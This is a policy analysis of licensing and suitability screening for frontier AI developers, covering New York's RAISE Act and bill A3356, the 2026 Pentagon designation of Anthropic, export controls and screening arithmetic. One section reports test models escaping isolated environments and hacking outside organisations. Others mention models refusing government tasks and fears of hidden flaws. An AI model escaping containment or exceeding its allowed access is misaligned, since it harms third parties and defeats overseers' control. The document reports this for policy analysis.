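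A company that did get a hearing would have reasonable rights under section 509. It would normally receive at least 15 days' notice, and could bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine opposing witnesses. The department would not have to follow the rules of evidence, so it could rely on hearsay, as Nevada's regulators did against Frank Rosenthal. But its decision would have to be supported by a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that the facts were more likely true than not. The bill does not provide for closed evidence at the hearing, but it does make investigation reports confidential and protect them from subpoena. It does not explain how this fits with a company's right to answer the case against it.

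A refused applicant would have fewer rights than a licensee facing revocation. Section 513 requires the secretary to notify the applicant and return the licence fee, but does not require a hearing before the refusal or reasons for it. However, if the secretary rejects a change to a licensee's software, the secretary must explain why and describe how to get approval.

Appeals go to the department that made the decision, a weakness that export licensing shares. After a hearing, a company has 30 days to appeal in writing before the order becomes final. The developer could probably then challenge the decision in a New York court under Article 78, the state's usual procedure for challenging officials. That would be closer to judicial review than to merits review, although the court would also consider whether the decision had a rational basis.

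The bill's harshest sanction applies to individuals. If a hearing finds that a company has been running a high-risk system without registering it, the secretary may bar the people involved in developing it from getting a licence, now "or in the future". The bill sets no maximum length for the ban. It could apply to an engineer who had no say in whether the company registered, whereas the FCA's ban on Jes Staley was based on what he personally knew and approved.

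### The RAISE Act and its list of owners

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer. Accredited New York colleges are exempt for academic research, as is Empire AI, the state's public-private computing consortium.

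The registration duty applies only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It therefore covers established companies whose owners are already well known, but leaves a gap if the aim is to know who is behind frontier AI. A new company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it had much revenue. It would have to publish a basic report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents, but would not have to name its investors.

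Section 1428, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out separately, is worded like a licensing law. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. It also covers ownership, with different rules for private and public companies:

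- if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it lists everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, and everyone who did so in the previous five years
- if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only those who beneficially own 50 per cent or more

The five-year rule is useful because a questionable investor cannot avoid being listed by selling just before the company files. The 50 per cent rule reveals very little, because most large public companies have no majority shareholder and their lists could be empty. Neither of the Perlman brothers, for example, held enough of Caesars World to appear on such a list. A private AI developer that floated on the stock market could stop naming most of its investors, even if the same people still had the most influence.

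The Act also does not require developers to list their directors and executives, lenders, large customers or the compute providers they depend on, though other regulators examine these kinds of associate. A private developer could omit an investor who owns 4 per cent of it and sits on its board.

Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. The Act does not define a material change, though a new 5 per cent owner of a private company would presumably be one. The company reports such an owner, but the sale does not require permission, whereas buying 10 per cent of a British bank does.

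### Whether DIGIT can reject an owner

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, administers the Act and reports to the department's superintendent. The superintendent also applies the Banking Law's character test to lenders and cheque cashers, so the department already has experience investigating applicants.

The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no comparable power over AI developers. It does not require a developer to be fit and lists no grounds for rejecting an owner. A company meets section 1428 by filing a complete and truthful statement and paying its share. DIGIT could tell a company that its form was incomplete, but under the Act it could not turn the company away for having an investor with a criminal record or ties to a hostile government, as long as the form correctly named that investor. The Act also does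 not provide for suspending or revoking a registration.

DIGIT could ask for more information, since the statement must contain whatever the office requires. It can also make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. It might use these powers to learn the names of directors or smaller shareholders. A rule letting it refuse unsuitable directors or shareholders would be much harder to defend, because the legislature authorised reporting and disclosure and never mentioned fitness.

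DIGIT must publish the names of the developers that have filed. The Act does not clearly state whether DIGIT may also publish the names of their owners, but it expressly withholds only the developers' contact details. If the owners' names were published, journalists or a federal body such as CFIUS could look into an investor whom DIGIT itself had no power to reject.

Over time the office will learn more about how developers behave than about who owns them. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send DIGIT summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the current deadline for these summaries as 30 days after the end of each quarter. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe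 it did. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties would produce the kind of compliance record that gambling and financial regulators use to judge suitability, but the RAISE Act does not let DIGIT use it that way.

The state has had little time to prepare. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the registration portal opened on 10 November, less than two months before the deadline (Infobae, 2026, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*). Hochul also said that the state could require further safeguards, such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026). A3356 already includes a version of this, which would require every licensee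 to be able to shut down its system safely and indefinitely.

A new state research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Hochul said the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word". But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* noted that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models. The centre's work covers models and safety plans, so the state will still rely mainly on companies' own statements about who owns them, much as the FCA first relied on Barclays' letter about Staley.

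### Penalties for failing to register

A company that operates without a current statement, or files a false one and does not correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. It must also pay any contribution it owes to the regulator's costs. A full year without registering would cost a developer $365,000 in penalties, which is less than 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for one just above the $500 million threshold. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would charge a developer that avoided its testing programme $1 million a day.

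The attorney general can seek larger penalties in court, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes certain misleading statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. A disclosure statement is arguably a document the company must send, so a refusal to register might also expose it to the higher penalties. National Law Review describes the two sets of penalties as distinct, and no court has yet had to decide how they interact.

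Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit on 17 November to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers reported that the state may take action against companies that do not register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. The Act does not expressly authorise a court to stop an unregistered developer from operating. The attorney general might use her general power under New York law to seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly acts illegally. If a court granted one, the company would have to obey the ban in section 1428, but it could lift the ban by filing the missing form.

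The RAISE Act requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and prohibits them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general's penalties under the Act apply only to large frontier developers. A company with little revenue could therefore break these rules without facing a fine under the Act, although other laws might still apply.

### Bills in Congress

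Federal bills have mostly focused on what frontier models can do rather than on their developers' character. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced S.5616, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to address the risk that frontier models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill also focused on models' capabilities.

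H.R. 10538, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, reportedly includes 10-year industry bans for individuals. Like a suitability test, such a ban applies to a specific person, but its fixed length makes it more predictable than A3356's open-ended bar on future licences. The bans would not screen newcomers to the industry unless Congress added a check for them.

The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closer to assessing a company's owners because it sets a limit on investors from countries such as China. But a company over the limit would only be denied an exemption from export licensing, and could still train a frontier model in the United States. This bill and any others still pending when the new Congress takes over in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

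## US government restrictions on Anthropic in 2026

No American law requires a licence to train a frontier model, but in 2026 two federal departments restricted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In March the Defense Department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and in June the Commerce Department put export controls on two of the company's models. Neither department was deciding a licence application, but the Defense Department came to argue about whether it could trust Anthropic, much as a casino regulator does about an applicant.

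### The contract dispute

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic thoroughly before their dispute. Its security agency spent 18 months on the vetting before giving the company a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the department did not treat those terms as a security risk.

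That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted no restrictions on lawful use because he thought that elected leaders should make military decisions and that a supplier should not have a veto.

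On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

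### Two designations

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each invoking a different law. The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. Congress wrote it because it worried that global supply chains exposed military computer systems to attack. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts and stop contractors from using that supplier's products in their work for the department. Neither law prevents a company from training models or selling them to other customers.

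Even so, the announcements led more than 100 corporate customers to contact Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Anthropic did not receive the reasons with the letters. Anthropic (2026) told the appeal court in Washington that it received the determination under the 2018 Act, dated 3 March, on 19 March. By then it had sued in two courts.

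### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the government's case under section 3252 in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its limits. Because nobody can fully inspect how an AI model works, he wrote, the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

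Michael also objected to Anthropic's conduct. He said the company demanded limits beyond those in the law, wanted a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity and questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call. The complaint about active operations was weaker, because it concerned an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier, and Amodei had since told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

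Anthropic answered the technical claims with evidence that the government did not contest. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Anthropic can change the model only by training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. That risk is harder to rule out, because a test can miss behaviour that a developer has concealed. But any AI supplier could hide a flaw, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models, which left the department's loss of trust in Anthropic as the only difference.

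### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge to section 3252 and to the two announcements, and provisionally blocked all the measures on 26 March. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had linked the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum. The government therefore had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the criticism. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, and pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years before anyone acted against it.

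This was a serious argument, since turning down contract terms is different from criticising the government in public. Lin rejected it because the same limits had applied for two years and nobody in the department had called the company a risk. The two sides had also kept negotiating, and on 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government thought the continuing talks proved that it was not punishing speech. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and would then have quietly settled. The email could also mean that the department was using the designation to get better terms, which would not be a security reason either.

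Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, as it should have done for Ralls over its wind farms. Anthropic's response could have corrected Michael's mistake about access to installed models. Secrecy was no reason to withhold notice, because the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

The designation also failed under section 3252. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not an open disagreement about a contract. The law also requires the secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain this to Congress, but Hegseth asserted the conclusion without discussing any alternatives. The department's own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.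 Instead, Michael, who was a party to the negotiation with Anthropic, assessed the company's trustworthiness. New Jersey, by contrast, keeps its casino investigators separate from the commissioners who decide.

The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some of its claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Her ruling also allows the Defense Department to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

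### The appeal court in Washington

A&O Shearman explained that companies can challenge a designation under the 2018 Act only in the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The department reconsidered the designation in June and reaffirmed it, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

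On 25 September the judges upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision and had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the 2018 Act does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. The majority read the Act's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which covers a supplier that limits its product openly and for good reasons.

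Anthropic had disputed the evidence as well as the law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude, its theoretical ability to supply altered updates, and occasions when the model had reportedly refused government tasks. It adds that Anthropic later resolved those problems. In California, the government had cited a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers.

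The two courts were partly describing different things. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its contractual ban on certain uses, since it cannot see what the department does or intervene. But training affects which instructions a model follows, and an army has good reason to consider that before relying on the model. The problem with the majority's reading is that it could cover many AI developers, because they commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

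Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading better fits an open dispute, which the department could still have dealt with by changing suppliers.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its rehearing petition that the judges treated the procedural failings as harmless because an earlier chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Ralls*, in which the same court refused to assume that a response would be useless. In August 2026, the court had also ruled for Hesai, which the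 Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company, and said it could not presume that a chance to reply would have made no difference.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

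In the meantime the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, so military contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Defense Department. Other federal agencies can buy it because Anthropic's victory in California ended the wider ban.

### The export controls of 12 June

The Commerce Department's action concerned Anthropic's models rather than the company's trustworthiness as a supplier. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, which raised fears that it could also help hackers. On 12 June, the department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the controls removed both models from public access and calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

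Export controls are meant to restrict what foreigners can receive, but a company that offers a model online may be unable to reliably keep foreign users out. This is probably how an export rule could cut off Americans too.

Federal agencies had meanwhile shown interest in using Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials before making the model available outside the company, and in April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. A tool that finds weaknesses in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, so the government could consistently want Mythos for its own defence and want to keep it from others. These contacts therefore weaken the claim that Anthropic was a potential saboteur much more than they weaken the case for export controls.

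Anthropic would have had few ways to challenge the controls in court, because the limits on judicial review of chip licences also apply to them. It could still have alleged unconstitutional retaliation, and the Defense Department's conduct would have given the claim some support. But a court would probably have given more weight to a fear of hacking than to Michael's theory about access to installed models.

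### The June order and the voluntary framework

On 2 June, ten days before the export controls, Trump signed an executive order on AI that led to a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the export controls starkly contradict that promise. Read strictly, the order limits only what its own section authorises, so it does not stop the Commerce Department from using its existing powers under export law. That distinction would do little to reassure a developer worried about losing access to its market.

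OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic. It said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. It had told the government who those partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the request "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

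The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check which standards it sets or whether officials apply them equally to competing developers.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a de facto licensing system. It says the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, without explicit authority from Congress. The export controls on Anthropic act as a warning to any developer that might refuse a "voluntary" request.

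The think tank worries most about favouritism. A secret system would let officials give only one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's release while a rival in which the president's family had invested went ahead. The article does not claim that either has happened. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

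The GPT-5.6 launch is the best evidence for the argument, because OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and then waited for approval. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had no choice. OpenAI may have feared being treated like Anthropic, but it may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer or have shared some of the government's concerns. No developer has publicly tested what would happen if it released a model against the administration's wishes.

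Even if the system is licensing in practice, it differs from most suitability screening. The requests about GPT-5.6 concerned a model's release, and no official had to decide whether OpenAI's owners or managers were fit to run the company. The choice of "trusted partners" came closer to a judgement about people, because it determined who could use the model first. OpenAI did not explain in its statement what made a partner trustworthy.

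### What the courts could check

Anthropic won in California partly because section 3252 contained a definition and a list of steps that Lin could compare with what officials had done. The statute did not stop Hegseth from announcing the decision before anyone had written down the reasons, but it gave the court grounds to overturn that decision. The 2018 Act, as the D.C. Circuit read it, gave Anthropic much less basis for a challenge. An unpublished framework gives a company even less, unless a court orders the government to disclose it.

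A company that agrees to a government request may have no decision to challenge. OpenAI delayed its launch without receiving a formal refusal, so it had no obvious order to challenge in court. If the government could have stopped the launch only by refusing a licence, OpenAI could have asked for reasons and appealed.

Retaliation is also hard to prove when officials are discreet. Trump and Hegseth denounced Anthropic's politics and rhetoric on social media, and Lin relied heavily on their posts. An official who disliked a developer's opinions but wrote only that the company had lost the department's trust would leave far less evidence. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say clearly whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, though Lin thought it obviously could not.

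The courts also worked at very different speeds. Lin suspended the measures within a month of the announcements, which limited the damage while she considered the case. The D.C. Circuit left the designation it was reviewing in force from March, so by the time Anthropic lost, it had been shut out of defence work under the 2018 Act for more than six months. A smaller developer that depended on military customers might not have survived that long.

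The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Officials could then act quickly against a dangerous model, and the developer would have a published rule and a decision it could contest. The proposal would not settle how much judges should defer to claims about national security. That unsettled question is the main reason Anthropic could win in San Francisco and lose in Washington on much the same facts.

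## Whether suitability screening could govern frontier training and large compute

Neither department's case against Anthropic concerned the company's owners, whom a casino or bank regulator would examine early on. To see what difference such an examination would make, suppose a private company runs 100,000 AI chips, enough to train a frontier model in about a month, and develops its own models on them. It earns more than $500 million a year. A holding company owns 30 per cent of its shares, and a man with a fraud conviction owns 60 per cent of the holding company. His indirect stake is 60 per cent of 30 per cent, or 18 per cent.

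### One applicant under twelve tests

The table predicts how each regime would treat an application from this company. It assumes that the man is a citizen of the screening country and that his fraud had nothing to do with AI. For the two export regimes, it also assumes that the chips are going to a site outside the United States.

| Regime | What it would ask | Who bears the burden | Likely result |
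|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada casinos | Does he have good character, and do his associations endanger the public interest? | Applicant | Refusal unless he leaves |
| New Jersey casinos | Is he qualified, and is his offence on the disqualifying list? | Applicant, by clear and convincing evidence | Refusal unless he sells or shows that an old conviction should not count |
| Victorian casinos | Are the company's associates of good repute, and should anyone hold more than 5 per cent? | Applicant | He must sell most of his stake |
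| British gambling | Who owns and finances the company, and how serious, old and relevant is the conviction? | Applicant | Probably refusal, but an old offence might not prevent a licence |
| Dutch Bibob Act | Does he control or finance the company, and is there a serious danger of crime? | Public body | A permit, perhaps with conditions, unless proceeds of the fraud paid for the site |
| British banking | Is someone who controls 30 per cent of the votes reputable and financially sound? | Applicant for a new bank; regulator for a purchase of an existing one | Objection to him as an owner |
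| US foreign-investment review | Would a foreigner gain control, and is there a security threat? | Government, which needs credible evidence | No review, because he is American |
| US telecoms | Could a foreign state use the company, and does the company keep its promises? | Largely the company | No foreign-control objection, though the fraud may raise doubts about trust |
| US validated end-user status for data centres (abolished in 2026) | Who are the owners and customers, and is the site secure? | Applicant, which needs a unanimous vote | Delay or refusal while he remains |
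| US chip export rule of November 2026 | Are large customers, or their parent companies, based in a restricted country? | Largely the supplier | Depends on the customers, not on his conviction |
| New York bill A3356 | Do the company's character and associates command the community's confidence? | Secretary of state, who must find it unfit | Unpredictable |
| New York RAISE Act | Who owns 5 per cent or more? | Company, which must file a true statement | Registration, with his name on the form |

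The conviction matters more to regulators worried about crime than to those worried about foreign states. If the man were a Chinese citizen with no criminal record, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States might scrutinize him closely, but a Dutch municipality would have no grounds to refuse him.

The drafters of an AI licensing law would have to decide why a fraud conviction should count. The best reason is that regulators depend on developers to report their safety tests truthfully, and a dishonest owner could press managers to hide a bad result. That is a good reason to examine anyone who can influence the company, but a poor one for rejecting a passive investor over a minor fraud committed decades ago.

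### Hidden owners, removable people and conditions

The figure of 18 per cent understates the man's influence. Because he owns most of the holding company, he can normally decide how it votes its entire 30 per cent. He could also add more holding companies to the chain, keeping 60 per cent of each. His indirect stake would fall to 10.8 per cent with two holding companies, about 6.5 per cent with three and 3.9 per cent with four, but he would still control 30 per cent of the votes. A law that required the names of everyone with at least 5 per cent, and calculated stakes by multiplying the percentages, would miss him once there were four. A useful test therefore has to count control as well as ownership.

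After finding him, the regulator can license the company on condition that he leaves, much as New Jersey did with the Perlman brothers. But a developer cannot normally force an investor to sell, so an AI law could give existing developers time to adopt forced-sale clauses like those New Jersey requires of casino companies. If he stayed, license conditions could keep him and his nominees off the board and away from model weights and safety decisions. These conditions would work better with an investor who wants profits than with one who wants the technology for a foreign government, because the second may need only one cooperative employee to get it.

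Recent federal proposals make little use of these tools. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes Dario Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. These measures address companies' conduct and their models' capabilities, regardless of who owns the companies.

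The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, is closer to a licensing law. After a pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new federal department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill's threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of New York's, and 100,000 chips could reach it in about three days. Companies would also have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

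The sponsors' summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers monitoring AI systems and removing dangerous capabilities, but does not mention vetting owners. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Wilkins thought it unclear whether the party's moderates would support the bill.

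### Nine dangerous customers and 250 false alarms

Vetting a cluster's owners does not determine who may rent its chips, and screening customers could flag many more harmless ones than dangerous ones. Suppose a compute provider has 5,000 customers, 10 of whom are dangerous, and its check catches 90 per cent of dangerous customers but also flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous customers and about 250 harmless ones, so only about one in 29 flagged customers will be dangerous.

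The burden of proof determines what happens to the other 28. If customers must prove they are harmless, as casino applicants in New Jersey must prove they are qualified, the provider will turn away many harmless businesses. If the provider must justify each refusal, it must investigate about 259 cases. At 20 hours each, that is roughly 5,200 hours, or a year's work for three people, which a large provider could afford.

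A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 8 dangerous customers and 12 or 13 harmless ones flagged, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Often they would not be. For example, if two people have similar names, both checks may match a harmless customer to the wrong person's record.

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would spare about 200 harmless customers from being flagged. This would help more than catching the one dangerous customer, out of ten, that the screening would miss.

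The results also improve if the provider screens only its largest customers. Suppose 50 of them rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and 2 of those are dangerous. The same check would flag, on average, 1.8 dangerous customers and 2.4 harmless ones, few enough for someone to study each case carefully. But the provider would not screen a customer who needs only a few hundred chips to misuse a finished model.

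Developers are easier to screen than cloud customers because there are fewer of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier, so a regulator could spend months on each.

### Would screening have prevented the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office cited these incidents as evidence that the country needed his bill.

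The reported failures are poor evidence for checking owners' criminal records. They concerned how established companies contained and tested their models. No report traced them to an owner with criminal connections, so all three companies could have passed a check for links to organised crime beforehand.

A test of competence might have done better, but only if officials kept applying it after they granted the licence. When a company applied, they would mostly have seen experienced staff and ample money. The weaknesses would have shown up in how the companies ran their tests, such as who checked that an environment was isolated and how soon anyone noticed that a model had left it.

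*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something close to this continuing check. Outside auditors with deep access to confidential information would assess a developer's systems and practices and verify its safety and security claims. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, as at large banks and nuclear plants. It argues that outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong. At OpenAI, for example, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack after it happened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

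Regulators could also test candour. OpenAI may have discovered the four other services only after its first statement, so its later admission does not prove that it had hidden anything. A regulator would want to know when the company found out, and would need internal logs to check the answer because, as the FCA learned from the Staley case, a carefully worded letter can reveal very little.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing individual engineers instead of companies. She argues that engineers either do not know how to build better systems or have orders not to, and that a profession with its own standards would help them resist their employers. A licensed engineer told to skip a containment test would have a professional reason to refuse. The proposal is less convincing when a failure results from several teams' decisions, none of them clearly negligent. The British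 Senior Managers regime addresses that problem by making a named executive responsible for each part of a bank.

### Developers that may be too important to refuse

Refusing a licence to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta would remove a large part of a very small industry. The developer's customers, lenders and suppliers would all have reasons to oppose a refusal. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and reportedly cannot cancel about 80 per cent of this ($414 billion). It argues that once Anthropic also has public shareholders expecting quarterly results, the company will have a powerful incentive to resist any pause. It calls for Congress to introduce licensing before developers sell shares to the public.

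A share sale would also make Anthropic's owners harder to screen, since the company could gain many thousands of new ones and would no longer have to name most of them under the RAISE Act.

The best reply is that a regulator rarely has to choose between a full licence and closure. It could refuse permission for the next training run while letting customers keep using the current model. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This suggests a developer can postpone training and stay in business, although a voluntary delay of six weeks is much less disruptive than an indefinite refusal.

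The authorities could also prepare to put a temporary manager in charge, as Victoria did before it decided whether Crown was suitable. An AI developer would be harder for a temporary manager to run than a casino, because its researchers could resign and join a competitor. Keeping an existing model available would probably require fewer researchers than developing a new one.

Smaller penalties are also more credible. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let the government dissolve a company that broke its rules, and Sanders and Casar call this the "corporate death penalty". A developer whose models run in banks and government offices may doubt that the government would dissolve it. Its executives have more reason to fear the bill's 10-year industry bans, because the company could replace them and keep operating.

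### Moving abroad, splitting the work and starting from open weights

A developer that fails suitability screening in one country could train its model in another. The United States can make this difficult for developers that need American chips, since its export controls apply to clusters overseas. But these controls do little to stop a developer with another source of chips, and officials may relax them for an ally, as they did for G42. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also direct the government to seek international agreements. A country could also require a licence before a foreign developer sold its models there, which would protect that country's market but would not stop the training.

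Splitting the work between sites is easier to deal with, at least in theory. Suppose a law requires a licence for any site with more than 50,000 chips. The invented applicant could avoid the requirement by putting 10,000 chips at each of ten sites. Sending data between sites would slow the training, but the company might accept the delay. If the law instead counted all the chips under common control, the company would need a licence.

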